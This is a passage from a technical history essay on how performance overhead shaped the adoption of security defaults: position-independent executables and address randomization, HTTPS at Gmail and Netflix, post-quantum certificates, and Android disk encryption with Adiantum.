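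Start-up time was also a concern, because PIE programs can't benefit from prelink, a tool Fedora used to work out library addresses in advance so that programs start faster. Kholia found that prelink saved at most 250 milliseconds when starting LibreOffice, a saving one committee member thought "rather large". In separate tests of the system's program loader, Red Hat found that PIE added between 0.2 and 11 milliseconds per start.

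The proposal returned on 7 January 2015, this time for all processor types. The announcement, Reznik (2015), *F22 System Wide Change*, argued that many packages lacked PIE even where the rules required it, and that most packages may process untrusted input. In the discussion that followed, Kholia (2015) pointed out that phones already required PIE despite their limited processors and batteries. (Most phones used ARM processors, which have more registers than 32-bit x86, so this comparison was less relevant to old PCs.)

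Jelinek replied with his 2.1% measurement and put the overhead on 32-bit x86 at 10% to 30%. Trmač (2015) called the compiler the first significant example of a program that PIE would really slow down. PIE would affect only programs that were limited by the processor, did their heavy work outside shared libraries and were not already subject to the PIE rule. He wrote that the protection was well worth it if the main effect was longer build times. He was less sure about 32-bit x86, and in an earlier message had wavered between finding the overhead too high and thinking that 32-bit machines no longer justified a separate default.

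The committee refused the change for Fedora 22 by seven votes to none because of the work involved. Fedora would have had to rebuild every package, and one member explained in the committee's ticket, *F23 System Wide Change*, opened by jreznik (2015), that the rebuild would expose unrelated failures for package maintainers to fix. A few weeks later the committee approved the same change for Fedora 23, with five votes in favour and no exception for 32-bit processors.

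The published 64-bit overhead was the same in both debates, so a fall in overhead can't explain why the committee changed its mind. By the second debate, Fedora had dropped prelink as a default, some of the people involved were different, and PIE had worked on a large scale on phones. The new version of GCC was also expected to bring a small speed gain, and Florian Weimer of Red Hat, quoted by Gilmore (2015), wrote that it would reduce the overhead "even further". But supporters noted that the change would work with the existing compiler too.

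The worst slowdown after the change came from another setting that Fedora turned on at the same time. It made each program look up all its library functions at start-up instead of when first needed. The build of one package, which started many short-lived programs, took 3 minutes 30 seconds instead of 2 minutes 30 seconds, or 40% longer. The setting also stopped some graphics drivers and zsh shell modules from loading.

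### When the defaults changed

Some small Linux distributions, including Hardened Gentoo, built everything as PIE from 2003, according to isopenbsdsecu.re's *Position independent code*. The major desktop Linux distributions were among the last to adopt it. Three systems provide dates for both kinds of x86 processor:

| System | PIE by default on 64-bit x86 | PIE by default on 32-bit x86 |
|---|---|---|
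| OpenBSD | version 5.3, May 2013 | version 5.5, May 2014 |
| Fedora | version 23, 2015 | version 23, 2015 |
| Ubuntu | version 16.10, 2016 | version 17.10, 2017 |

OpenBSD enabled PIE by default as part of a general policy. Stumpf writes that its developers turn on as many protections as possible by default and see what breaks, partly because attackers can use optional settings to turn protections off. In *OpenBSD 5.3 released*, Henderson (2013) announced the first release with PIE by default, which covered seven processor families. After OpenBSD made PIE the default on 32-bit x86, Henderson (2014) acknowledged some loss of speed but had received no reports of major problems.

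Ubuntu built only 27 programs as PIE in version 11.10, citing an overhead of 5% to 10%. Ubuntu's *Default compiler and linker flags* explains that 64-bit processors did not have the same penalty, so they got PIE by default first. In May 2016, the Ubuntu developer Beattie (2016) wrote in *disable -pie when gcc has it enabled by default* that there were no plans to make PIE the default on 32-bit x86. Ubuntu made that change the next year because it considered the security benefits significant enough.

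Microsoft introduced ASLR in Windows Vista, released to consumers in 2007. Since Visual Studio 2010, Microsoft's compiler has marked new programs as compatible with ASLR by default. Windows adjusts the addresses inside a program while loading it, so the running code doesn't need to reserve a register. Apple fully supported PIE from iOS 4.3 and Mac OS X 10.7, both released in 2011, and its development tools produced it by default. Apple's *Building a Position Independent Executable* gives the security benefit of random addresses as the reason. Apple could also require PIE of any developer selling through its App Store.

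Google compiled Android's own programs as position-independent executables (PIE) from version 4.1, in 2012, to protect them against memory bugs. Android 5.0, in 2014, would not run most programs that weren't PIE. Kralevich (2015), of Android's security team, reported hearing no complaints about speed on ARM or x86 in almost two years of use. Outside developers' apps had always used position-independent code, so the new default made little difference that users could notice.

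### Was overhead the deciding factor?

Comparing 32-bit and 64-bit x86 processors is close to a natural experiment, because the same developers compiled largely the same source code for both. By Payer's figures, the overhead was three to four times as high on 32-bit processors as on 64-bit ones. OpenBSD and Ubuntu both switched their 64-bit versions first, and Ubuntu gave the difference in overhead as its reason, so overhead did affect the order of adoption.

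But it explains little of the delay. The 32-bit version followed within about a year on OpenBSD and Ubuntu, and at the same time on Fedora, although it was still not nearly as fast as the 64-bit one. The wait for PIE on 64-bit processors was much longer, from the first compiler support in 2003 until 2013 on OpenBSD, 2015 on Fedora and 2016 on Ubuntu. Most PCs were still 32-bit in the first of those years, which accounts for part of it. In 2014 the security organization CERT asked Linux vendors what was stopping them from using PIE everywhere on 64-bit systems, and Solar Designer answered "Laziness, other priorities" for his own distribution.

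The comparison is weak because the processors differed in more than overhead. ASLR protects 32-bit programs less well, since an attacker has fewer positions to guess among, so a vendor weighing drawbacks against benefits would have put 32-bit machines last even if PIE had slowed both equally. The same shortage of registers also broke some programs on 32-bit x86. Henderson reports that hand-written assembly code, mostly in games, caused trouble by overwriting the register PIE relies on. By 2017, slowing down 32-bit PCs also mattered less because so few people depended on them.

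Engineering work caused delays on both processor types. Distributions wanted a GCC option that made PIE the default, but the patch missed the deadline for GCC 5 because nobody had reviewed it, according to Daniel Micay, a security developer quoted by Kralevich. Arch Linux developers had rejected a temporary workaround and decided to wait for that patch. Ubuntu's trial rebuild, described in *Notes about enabling PIE by default in gcc for amd64*, succeeded for the vast majority of packages but exposed a bug in older Linux kernels that stopped 16 packages from building, including Firefox and Git. The text editor Emacs needed an exception on several systems because its build process saves a copy of memory containing fixed addresses.

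Overhead was probably a good reason to leave PIE off for processor-bound programs on 32-bit machines. It seems a weaker reason on 64-bit machines, where developers appear to have repeated it for years though few measured the overhead.

### What randomization leaves open

ASLR works only while the addresses stay secret. Some bugs let an attacker read memory, and a single leaked address can reveal much of the layout because distances within a library are fixed. The damage was worse on Linux, according to Stumpf, because the kernel picked one random position for the first object and placed the others in sequence after it. An address leaked from a PIE program therefore revealed the location of every library too. The researchers who named this weakness offset2lib proposed a patch, but Linux had not adopted it by March 2015.

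To save start-up time, Android creates every app by copying a running process called the zygote, and each copy keeps the zygote's memory layout. Micay pointed out that nearly all apps and many services therefore shared the same addresses, which made PIE much less useful on Android. Web servers that copy themselves to handle new connections have a similar problem, because an attacker can keep guessing against an unchanged layout. Stumpf cites an attack of this kind that took full control of a server in 20 minutes. Starting a fresh program for each connection would prevent such attacks but might be too slow for a busy web server.

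Attackers can't always use a memory leak to defeat randomization. Copperhead, which developed a hardened version of Android, notes that a program with a suitable bug often has no way to send the leaked memory to the attacker. Position-independent executables (PIE) left memory bugs in place, but they made many attacks harder at an overhead of a few percent or less.

### Later defences against memory bugs

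Stopping the faulty memory access itself takes more work, because something has to check each access as it happens. In 2015, Intel tried to speed this up by adding Memory Protection Extensions (MPX) to its processors. For each pointer (a stored memory address), MPX kept the lowest and highest addresses that the program could legitimately reach through it. The processor had only four registers for these limits, so programs often had to fetch them from tables in memory. *Intel MPX Explained* (Oleksenko et al., 2018) reported that programs ran about 50% slower on average. MPX also conflicted with common C programming habits and could give wrong results in programs with several threads. Both the overhead and the poor compatibility counted against it, and GCC removed support in 2019, followed by the Linux kernel in 2020.

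Bounds checks in C++ libraries cover less but slow programs down far less. When a program asks for the tenth item of a list with nine items, the library stops the program instead of reading whatever comes next. Google reported in November 2024 that it had turned on such checks across its server software with an average overhead of 0.3%, and that they had exposed more than 1,000 bugs. Compilers had become good at removing checks that could never fail, and Google used records of real program runs to optimize the rest. The checks don't cover code that uses raw pointers. In 2025 the C++ standards committee added a hardened library mode to the C++26 standard.

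Apple introduced Memory Integrity Enforcement in September 2025. It is always on for the kernel and more than 70 other processes in the iPhone 17 line. The system gives each block of memory a small tag and puts a matching tag in the pointer to it. The processor compares the two at each access and stops the program if they differ. Apple designed the chip, the operating system and the memory allocator together, and devoted chip area and memory to the tags so that the checks would be fast enough to leave on.

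## Encrypting the web

Address randomization helps protect a program from hostile data, while HTTPS protects data crossing a network. Without HTTPS, anyone who runs a Wi-Fi hotspot or a router along the way can read and alter web traffic. HTTPS sends web pages over an encrypted connection, which a protocol called TLS (Transport Layer Security) sets up. Netscape developed its predecessor, SSL, in 1994, and engineers still use both names. *SSLShader*, by Jang, Han and colleagues, reports that fewer than 0.5% of active sites had the certificate that HTTPS requires in 2011, and attributes this mainly to the computing work that encryption required of servers.

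### Where TLS adds work

A TLS connection begins with a handshake. Around 2010, it usually went like this:

1. The browser sends a greeting that lists the encryption methods it supports.
2. The server picks a method and sends its certificate, in which an organization that browsers trust (a certificate authority) confirms that a particular public key belongs to the site.
3. The browser checks the certificate, picks a random secret, encrypts it with the public key and sends it.
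4. The server decrypts the secret with its private key. Both sides then derive the same session keys from it.
5. Both sides encrypt everything that follows with the session keys, using a much faster cipher.

Step 4 is the slow one. Under RSA, then the usual public-key method, the server decrypts a message *C* by computing *C*^*d* mod *n*, where *d* and *n* are numbers of 1,024 bits or more. The browser's side uses a small exponent, such as 65,537, and runs 20 to 60 times faster. Longer keys are safer, but doubling the length gives the server roughly eight times the work.

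The handshake also delays the page. Opening any web connection takes one round trip between browser and server, and a full TLS handshake of this kind took two more. If a round trip takes 100 milliseconds, the page starts loading 200 milliseconds later. A browser that has visited the site recently can resume its old session, which avoids the RSA calculation and one of the two extra round trips.

The faster cipher in step 5 adds work for every byte. The usual choice today is AES, which scrambles data in 16-byte blocks, putting each through 10 to 14 rounds of changes. In 2010 Intel began selling server processors with instructions that each carry out a whole AES round. Many early phones had no such instructions, which made encrypting their storage slow. Jang and colleagues explain that the handshake accounts for most of the overhead when a site sends small files, and the cipher for most of it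 when the files are large.

TLS also has indirect overheads. Internet providers can't keep copies of pages they can't read, and a server can't use some of its fastest ways of sending a file if it has to encrypt the contents first.

### What operators expected in 2008

Early measurements gave operators good reason to worry about the overhead of TLS. In *Performance Analysis of TLS Web Servers*, Coarfa, Druschel and Wallach found that TLS cut the number of requests a Pentium III server could handle per second by a factor of 3.4 to 9 in the early 2000s. They replaced one part of TLS at a time with code that did nothing, to see how much each part contributed to the slowdown. Special hardware for RSA helped online shops most, because customers connected to the secure server only briefly to pay. A faster processor might be the better purchase for a site that sent everything over TLS, because browsers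 would resume more sessions.

In July 2008 members of the NANOG mailing list, a forum for North American network operators, discussed whether browsers should try HTTPS first. Bellovin (2008), a computer scientist at Columbia University, replied that server operators wouldn't agree to it because it was "too expensive, both in CPU and round trips". Most visits to a website are short, so each handshake serves very few pages. Bellovin had spoken to a system designer who wanted HTTPS but would have faced a tenfold increase in total system cost. Petach (2008) thought that paid mail services should encrypt everything but that free ones could hardly afford to. He predicted that encryption would become painful for Gmail once it had nearly as many users as Yahoo.

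Some members already had ways to reduce the overhead. Sam (2008) described handling TLS on hardware-assisted load balancers, which distribute incoming traffic among servers. Patrick (2008) pointed out that some Sun server chips encrypted data with almost no penalty, though he supposed the main processor still handled the handshakes.

Three years later, Jang and colleagues reported that one core of the latest processors could handle over 10,000 plain web requests per second but fewer than 2,000 encrypted transactions, even with short 1,024-bit keys. They proposed moving the encryption work to graphics cards, and their system reached 29,000 transactions per second on one server. At the time, few of the 500 most popular sites encrypted all their content by default.

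### Why Gmail needed no extra machines

Gmail had supported HTTPS from its launch, but by default it encrypted only the login. *Making security easier* (Rideout, 2008) announced a setting that encrypted the whole session, and said Google left it optional because HTTPS could slow mail down. In January 2010 Google made HTTPS the default. *Default https access for Gmail* (Schillace, 2010) said the company had spent months "researching the security/latency tradeoff". Users who trusted their network could still turn HTTPS off to gain speed.

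Google's engineers published the server figures that June in ImperialViolet's *Overclocking SSL* (2010), a write-up of their conference talk. They reported that Gmail had needed no additional machines or special hardware. On the front-end servers, TLS accounted for less than 1% of processor load and less than 2% of network traffic, and it used less than 10 kilobytes of memory per connection.

These figures look incompatible with those of Jang and colleagues, but both can be right, because the overhead depends on how much work follows each handshake. On their processor core, a plain request took about 0.1 milliseconds and an encrypted transaction about 0.5, so the handshake added roughly 0.4. If every request needs a new handshake, the server does five times the work. With 12 requests per handshake, the ratio Coarfa and colleagues assumed for an online shop, the overhead is 0.4 ÷ 1.2, or 33%.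 With 400 requests it is 1%. (This leaves out the cipher, which adds little for small files.)

People keep Gmail open for a long time, so one handshake can cover many requests. In 2008 Bellovin had applied the same reasoning to short visits, where a handshake covers fewer requests. Each Gmail request probably also took more work than sending a small stored file, which made the handshake a smaller share of the total. At the rate ImperialViolet gives, 1,500 handshakes per second per core, a load of 1% allows at most 15 full handshakes per second on each core. When the default changed, the technology writer Ou noted that Google was already performing a handshake at every login.

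The low overhead also depended on careful engineering and on cryptography that engineers would now reject. Google had patched its TLS software to use about 5 kilobytes of memory per connection instead of 50. Google preferred RC4, a fast cipher that later proved too weak, and its handshake rate was based on 1,024-bit keys. Forward secrecy, which keeps old traffic secret even if someone later steals the server's key, would have halved that rate. NANOG members were still arguing about processor load in November 2013. When one of them quoted Google's figures, Harry objected that RC4 was a poor defence against an attacker with a government's resources.

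Smaller companies could reasonably doubt that Google's experience applied to them. Nir (2013), of the security company Check Point, answered that a low-end server with four cores and standard software could manage 250 full handshakes per second and fill a 1-gigabit link, far more than a blog or local shop needed. Content delivery networks, which store copies of sites close to users, charged extra for TLS, but Nir thought this had more to do with signalling than with actual costs.

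### Slower pages and lost caches

Bellovin also objected to the round trips, which faster processors don't shorten. In *The Cost of the “S” in HTTPS*, Naylor, Finamore and colleagues (2014) loaded each of the 500 most popular sites 20 times with HTTP and 20 times with HTTPS. Over a 3G mobile connection, HTTPS added more than half a second on about 90% of the sites, and at least 1.2 seconds on a quarter of them. Over fibre, it added more than half a second on 40%. Some sites had simplified their HTTPS pages, apparently to avoid handshakes, so the slowdown might have been even greater if the HTTP and HTTPS pages had been identical.

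Resuming earlier sessions would have reduced the delay, but only 30% of connections in a separate sample of a million TLS connections did this. Engineers have since removed much of the delay. TLS 1.3, published in 2018, needs one round trip for a full handshake instead of two. HTTP/2, a newer version of the web protocol, fetches many files over one connection. Browsers support it only with encryption, so a site that moves to HTTPS can end up faster than before.

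Internet providers lose the benefit of caching when sites encrypt their traffic. Naylor and colleagues studied a European mobile operator whose cache, a store of recently requested files, served about 15% of requests. For 3 million subscribers, this cut traffic from the wider internet by 2 terabytes a day, or about 0.7 megabytes per subscriber. The operator would lose this entire saving if every site encrypted. Its proxy also compressed pages, which saved the average user 2.1 megabytes a day and some heavy users over 300 megabytes a month.

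Websites chose whether to adopt HTTPS, but this overhead fell entirely on providers and mobile users, who had no say in the decision. Overhead that falls on others does little to discourage adoption, and HTTPS spread quickly while the delays were still long. At a European provider with about 25,000 home customers, the share of web connections using HTTPS more than doubled in two years and reached 44.3% in September 2014.

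### Netflix and the cost of encrypting video

Unlike the short visits that worried Bellovin, Netflix's connections were long and carried huge files, so handshakes hardly mattered, but its servers had to encrypt every byte of video. In October 2014, Watson (2014), a Netflix engineer, reported that several servers sending all their video over HTTPS in a test had 30% to 53% less capacity than similar servers using HTTP. To compensate, Netflix would have needed 43% to 113% more servers (1 ÷ 0.70 and 1 ÷ 0.47). Watson put the cost over time at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars a year and said Netflix could not absorb it in the short term.

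Netflix had a stake in how this estimate was received. Watson sent it to mailing lists of the W3C, the web's main standards body, where members were debating whether browsers should restrict copy-protected video to HTTPS pages. He argued that a standard alone could not overcome such costs. The video files were already encrypted to prevent copying, so the main benefit of HTTPS for Netflix was to hide what people watched.

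Watson blamed the loss partly on the encryption itself, even with Intel's AES instructions, and partly on TLS preventing Netflix from using *sendfile*, a system call that sends a file straight from the kernel's memory to the network. Without encryption, the video never has to pass through the web server program. But TLS normally runs inside that program, so the kernel had to copy the data to the program, which encrypted it and passed it back. This added switches between the program and the kernel, and moved every byte through memory several more times.

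Netflix's engineers restored the fast path by moving the cipher into the kernel. The web server still performs the handshake, then gives the session keys to the kernel, which encrypts each piece of the file before sending it. Stewart and Long's *Improving High–Bandwidth TLS in the FreeBSD kernel* describes this work on FreeBSD, the free operating system that Netflix's video servers run. The first version, in 2015, brought only a small gain. The engineers then removed unnecessary copies and fixed a mistake that kept popular files out of the cache. They also preferred a form of AES called GCM, because the older form processed the data twice, once to encrypt it and once to detect tampering.

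The improved version increased output by up to 30%. On the newest of three test machines, output rose from about 29.5 to 36 gigabits per second, which filled the network link, while processor load fell from over 70% to about 50%. Processor time per unit of data, the measure Heiser recommends, fell by over 40%.

Gallatin (2022), in *The “other” FreeBSD optimizations used by Netflix to serve video at 800Gb/s*, later switched these improvements off one at a time on a single server with a 32-core processor:

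| Where the server encrypted the video | Highest stable output (gigabits per second) | Processor load |
|---|---|---|
| In the web server program | 90 | 80% |
| In the kernel, with ordinary AES code | 180 | 80% |
| In the kernel, with AES code tuned by Intel | 240 | 80% |
| On the network card | 375 | 53% |

Memory traffic explains most of the differences. At 400 gigabits per second, a server sends 50 gigabytes of video per second. When the kernel encrypts, the disk writes the data to memory, the processor reads it and writes an encrypted version, and the network card reads that version. These four transfers total 200 gigabytes per second. Encrypting in the web server program doubles the total to 400. This server's memory could handle only about 150. If the network card encrypts the data, the total falls to 100, the same as for unencrypted video.

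According to Gallatin (2021), *Serving Netflix Video at 400Gb/s on FreeBSD*, the network card's first firmware sustained only 75 gigabits per second per card, partly because the card had to track about 400,000 connections. Later versions reached 190. By 2022, a larger prototype with two processors had sent 731 gigabits per second of encrypted video. Facebook gained less from a similar change to Linux, which saved up to 7% of processor time, according to Dave Watson in *KTLS*.

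Netflix committed to HTTPS before most of these improvements were made. In April 2015, six months after the first report, Watson (2015) announced that the company would move both its site and its video to HTTPS over the coming year, at a cost that was still significant but "well justified by the privacy returns for our users". The kernel work had by then produced only a small first gain, though the engineers expected more. In 2014 Watson had estimated that new software could remove about 30% of the overhead within a year and new hardware 70% to 80% over several years. Netflix is the best evidence in the history of HTTPS that overhead could hold back a large company, but much of the later fall in overhead resulted from its decision to commit while the overhead was still high.

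### Threats, free certificates and hosting companies

Attacks and leaks pushed some large sites towards HTTPS. Google made HTTPS the default in Gmail just after news of repeated attempts to get into the accounts of Chinese human rights activists (Prince, 2010, *Google Gmail Switches HTTPS to Always On by Default*). Google had already been studying the change for months, so the attacks may have affected the timing more than the decision.

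In October 2010 a programmer released Firesheep, a browser add-on that let anyone on an open Wi-Fi network take over other people's logged-in accounts with a few clicks. The weakness was old, but Firesheep made it visible to people who had never thought about it. Facebook offered HTTPS as an option within months but did not make it the default for all users until 2013, which suggests that a public threat was not enough by itself.

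Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance, which began in June 2013, clearly influenced Google. The company made encryption between its data centres a top priority "after last summer's revelations", according to its *Staying at the forefront of email security and reliability*. It also stopped allowing unencrypted connections to Gmail. But HTTPS was already growing. Naylor and colleagues saw a sharp jump in April 2013, two months before the first disclosures, and attributed it to Facebook making HTTPS its default. YouTube moved to HTTPS in early 2014. Netflix then became the biggest driver of growth in encrypted traffic in North America, according to the network equipment maker Sandvine (2016).

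Most websites are small, and their owners were held back instead by having to buy a certificate, install it and remember to renew it. Certificates cost from about $60 to nearly $2,000 a year. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority that opened to the public in December 2015, issues free certificates and provides software that installs and renews them.

Mirian, Thompson and colleagues (2018), in *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail*, looked for factors associated with HTTPS adoption among the million most popular sites in August 2017. About 60% of the top 10,000 sites supported HTTPS, compared with 45% of the rest. Among smaller sites, a site's age and server software barely predicted whether it used HTTPS. Price and hosting company were better predictors. Let's Encrypt had issued 17% of the certificates on smaller sites but 4% of those on top sites. Of the smaller sites that changed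 certificate authority, 29% moved to Let's Encrypt, compared with 8% of the top sites that changed.

To compare hosting companies, the researchers opened accounts and built sites as an ordinary customer would:

| Where the smaller site was hosted | Sites with valid HTTPS | What the owner had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 81% | Nothing; free and automatic |
| Digital Ocean | 51% | Obtain and install a certificate |
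| OVH | 49% | Nothing; free and automatic |
| Owner's own servers | 25% | Everything |
| GoDaddy | 24% | Usually pay extra |

The pattern is suggestive but uneven. OVH turned HTTPS on automatically, yet its customers used it slightly less than Digital Ocean's, who had to set it up themselves. Digital Ocean rents out bare virtual machines, so its customers probably have more technical skill. Some OVH sites may also predate the automatic setting. Cloudflare's customers may have chosen it partly because they cared about security. Mirian and colleagues found correlations and did not claim causation.

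Still, their results suggest that performance overhead was not what was holding back HTTPS adoption in 2017. The busiest sites were ahead in adopting HTTPS, even though they had the most traffic to encrypt. The owner of a small site on a shared server would barely notice the extra load, and was more likely to notice a $75 fee or a page of instructions.

Browser makers also pressed sites to adopt HTTPS. Chrome and Firefox began labelling unencrypted pages as not secure, and Google favoured HTTPS sites in search results. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 30% and 45% of page loads in Chrome used HTTPS in 2015, and 95% to 99% by around 2020. Free certificates, automatic hosting, warnings and faster software all arrived in those five years, so their effects can't be separated using the overall numbers. Gmail's figures show that overhead was already low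 for at least one large service in 2010, before most of that growth. For ordinary sites, the main obstacles seem to have been price, effort and lack of interest. Overhead was a serious obstacle for companies that sent very large amounts of data and, earlier, for sites with many short visits.

### Browser defaults and larger signatures

Growth in HTTPS use has mostly stopped since 2020. In October 2025, HTTPS carried about 97% of visits to public sites in Chrome on Linux, 98% on Windows and over 99% on Android and Mac. Much of the remaining unencrypted traffic goes to private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router. Certificate authorities can't easily vouch for these because the same address belongs to different devices on different networks. Thompson and colleagues found that for many companies whose public sites still used HTTP, the change had "simply not received attention"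 and was not especially hard.

An attacker needs only one unencrypted visit to send a user to a hostile page, so in 2022 Chrome added an optional setting that tries HTTPS first and asks permission before opening a site without it. By October 2026 Google had made this the default for all users, as DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*. NANOG members had discussed a similar default 18 years earlier. This time Google was concerned about how often the warnings would interrupt users. In a trial, the median user saw less than one warning a week, partly because Chrome doesn't warn about private addresses or repeat warnings for sites the user visits regularly.

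Overhead has become important again because of quantum computers. A large enough one could forge the signatures in today's certificates, and the replacements are much bigger. ECDSA P-256, a common current method, has 64-byte signatures and 64-byte public keys. ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of the main post-quantum standard, has 2,420-byte signatures and 1,312-byte public keys. A typical handshake includes two public keys and five signatures, which come from the server, the certificate authorities and the public logs that record certificates. Switching to ML-DSA-44 would increase their total size from about 450 bytes to 14,724.

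Post-quantum signatures and keys are large enough to slow down connections. A server can send only a limited amount of data on a new connection before it must wait for a reply. In 2010 the limit was typically three packets, and ImperialViolet gave the example of Bank of America, whose four certificates totalled 4,914 bytes and forced an extra round trip. Most servers now start with ten packets, or about 14,600 bytes, but the post-quantum signatures and keys alone would exceed that.

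Merkle Tree Certificates avoid most of the increase. The certificate authority arranges a large batch of certificates in a tree of hashes (short fingerprints of data) and signs only the top. Browsers download the signed tops in advance. A server then proves that its certificate belongs to the tree by sending one 32-byte hash for each level. A tree of a million certificates requires 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. One signature and one public key bring the total to 4,372 bytes. A browser that hasn't downloaded the latest tops needs a larger certificate.

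Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (3 December 2026) calls these certificates necessary for a full move to post-quantum cryptography, and Google expects them to be available very early in 2027. Most other major browsers have announced support. From 15 March 2027, Google also plans for Chrome to stop trusting certificate authorities that sign with P-256 keys and to show a full-page warning on sites that still depend on them. Those sites won't need post-quantum certificates by that date, because they can switch to an authority with a stronger conventional key for now.

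## Disk encryption on Android phones

A thief can read the data stored on a phone unless the phone encrypts its storage. Google promised in September 2014 that new Android phones would encrypt storage by default, but withdrew the promise within six months because encryption made some of them too slow. In 2015 it required default encryption only on phones that could encrypt faster than a stated speed. This rule exempted many of the cheapest phones until 2019.

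### How a phone encrypts its storage

A phone's storage holds data in sectors, typically of 4,096 bytes. With full-disk encryption, the kernel encrypts each sector before writing it and decrypts it after reading it, so the overhead grows with the amount of data that apps read and write. Slow reads are worse than slow writes because an app usually has to wait for the data it reads, whereas the system can finish most writes in the background.

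The phone keeps the encryption key on the device, locked with the owner's passcode. If the owner hasn't set one, the phone uses a default passcode, and anyone who turns the phone on can read its contents. Owners without a passcode therefore get the full performance overhead but little protection. Threatpost's *Change to Lollipop Encryption Policy May Not Have Much Effect, Experts Say* made this point when Google withdrew its promise.

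### The promise and the Nexus 6

On 18 September 2014, Google announced that new phones running Android 5.0 (Lollipop) would be encrypted by default. Android had already offered encryption as an option for more than three years. Zeman (2014) reported in *Android L to Have Encryption Turned On By Default* that a spokeswoman told the Washington Post, "You won't even have to think about turning it on." Older phones that received the update stayed unencrypted unless their owners turned encryption on.

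Google's Nexus 6, made by Motorola, was one of the first Android phones encrypted by default. Motorola gave reviewers a version of its software without encryption so that they could test the same phone both ways. *Encryption and Storage Performance in Android 5.0 Lollipop* (Chester and Ho, 2014) found that encryption cut the speed of random reads by 62.9%, random writes by 50.5% and sequential reads by 80.7%, so reading a large file would take about five times as long.

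Chester and Ho had to change benchmarks to get these numbers. Their usual test relied on a timing function that had changed in Android 5.0, so it showed an older phone, the Nexus 5, writing 17 times faster after the update. Apps such as Messenger and Calendar were no smoother without encryption, though many readers had blamed it for the Nexus 6's jerky scrolling. Chester and Ho still called the loss of storage speed unacceptable and urged Google to reconsider encrypting by default or find a faster way to do it.

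According to Tom's Hardware's *Nexus 6 Performance With Android 5.1*, the phone's main chip had a hardware encryption engine, but the software left it off, so the ordinary processor cores did all the encryption and decryption. The engine may have been faster. Developers switched it on and off several times while preparing the next update, and finally left it off. Google would not explain why. The update did let the encryption code use more cores and faster instructions. Reads of large blocks became over 30% faster, but most operations on small blocks became slower.

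### Google's retreat

Google publishes a compatibility definition for each version of Android, which lists the requirements for a device to count as compatible. The *Android 5.0 Compatibility Definition* required phones with a lock screen to support encryption, but said only that they "SHOULD" turn it on by default. It added that Google expected to change this to "MUST" in future. The document's closing list of changes still said that new devices must have encryption enabled out of the box, which suggests that someone softened the rule late without updating the list.

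In March 2015, reporters noticed that new phones had appeared without default encryption. The Next Web cited the cheap second-generation Moto E and said that Ars Technica had also found unencrypted demonstration units of Samsung's expensive Galaxy S6. In a statement quoted by Pocketnow, Google blamed "performance issues on some Android partner devices". The best-documented slowdown was on Google's own Nexus 6.

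### The 50 MiB threshold

The rule that Google had predicted arrived with Android 6.0 in October 2015. If a device supported full-disk encryption and had AES performance "above 50MiB/sec", Google required encryption to be on by the time the owner finished setting up the device. (A MiB is 1,048,576 bytes.) *CDD*, the internal record of the change, described these devices as having "adequate AES crypto performance" (Jung, 2015). The rule included no reason for the 50MiB/sec threshold.

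Phones with less than 512 megabytes of memory available to the system did not have to support encryption at all. Google later used a memory cut-off for site isolation in Chrome on Android too. A phone that had launched on an older Android version with encryption off could keep it off after an update. The 50 MiB threshold also applied to verified boot, which checks at start-up that nobody has altered the system software, so a slow phone could lack both protections. Verified boot relies on hashes and signatures, not AES, so Google was presumably using AES speed as a rough sign of a capable processor.

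The effect on cheap phones was clear at the time. Sophos News (2015) warned that "budget devices may still end up unencrypted".

Many of those devices used processors without AES instructions, such as the ARM Cortex-A7. In *Adiantum*, Crowley and Biggers (2018) measured the speed of AES-256-XTS, a standard form of AES for disks, on a 1.19 GHz Cortex-A7. Decrypting one byte took 58.6 processor cycles, so one core could decrypt about 19 MiB per second, well under half the threshold. AES with a shorter, 128-bit key reached only 27 MiB per second.

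### How Adiantum avoids most of the AES work

Google had already solved this problem for HTTPS in 2014, when it chose ChaCha20, a stream cipher, for connections to devices without AES instructions. A stream cipher uses a key and a second number, called a nonce, to generate a sequence of random-looking bytes, which it combines with the data. ChaCha20 needs only additions, rotations and XORs (a bitwise comparison), which every processor can do quickly.

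A stream cipher needs a new nonce for each message. If a phone encrypted two versions of a sector with the same nonce, anyone who copied both could combine them to cancel out the cipher's random-looking bytes and see exactly how the versions differed. HTTPS can send a little extra data with each message to avoid this and to detect tampering. A disk sector has no spare room, because 4,096 bytes of data must fit into 4,096 bytes of storage. Letting every sector spill over into a second one would halve both the speed and the lifetime of the storage (Crowley and Biggers, 2019, *Adiantum* conference slides).

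Crowley and Biggers, both at Google, designed Adiantum to calculate the nonce from the data itself. It encrypts a sector as follows:

1. It splits the sector into a long part of 4,080 bytes and a short part of 16 bytes.
2. It computes a keyed hash of the long part and the sector's number, and adds the result to the short part. The hash combines two fast functions, NH and Poly1305.
3. It encrypts the short part with AES-256.
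4. It uses the result as the nonce for a version of ChaCha, which encrypts the long part.
5. It hashes the encrypted long part and subtracts that hash from the short part.

The output is exactly as long as the input, and a phone with the key can reverse each step. AES handles only one of the 256 16-byte blocks in each sector, so its slowness hardly matters.

The design also hides more than AES-XTS does. Changing one bit of data changes the nonce, and therefore the whole encrypted sector. Under AES-XTS, only the 16-byte block containing that bit changes, so someone who copies the storage at two different times can see more precisely where the owner changed data. Neither method has room to store a code for detecting tampering.

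Adiantum gains some of its speed by using 12 rounds of scrambling in ChaCha instead of the usual 20. The best published attack, from 2008, breaks 7 rounds, and the designers considered 12 a comfortable margin. They also proved that Adiantum is secure if 12-round ChaCha and AES-256 are secure.

The table shows their decryption results on the Cortex-A7, converted into speeds for one core that does nothing else:

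| Method | Cycles per byte | MiB per second | Microseconds per sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adiantum | 10.6 | 107 | 36 |
| Adiantum with 20-round ChaCha | 14.7 | 77 | 51 |
| Speck128/256-XTS | 15.8 | 72 | 54 |
| AES-128-XTS | 42.7 | 27 | 147 |
| AES-256-XTS | 58.6 | 19 | 202 |

An app that reads 40 megabytes when it starts would wait about 2 seconds for decryption with AES-256-XTS and under 0.4 seconds with Adiantum. The 20-round version of Adiantum would also have passed the 50 MiB threshold comfortably. Crowley and Biggers chose the faster version because they believed even an extra microsecond per sector could lead many users to give up encryption. They offered no data for this, and it seems unlikely that people would notice a microsecond, but their reasoning shows how much Google's engineers valued speed.

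### From a speed threshold to a universal rule

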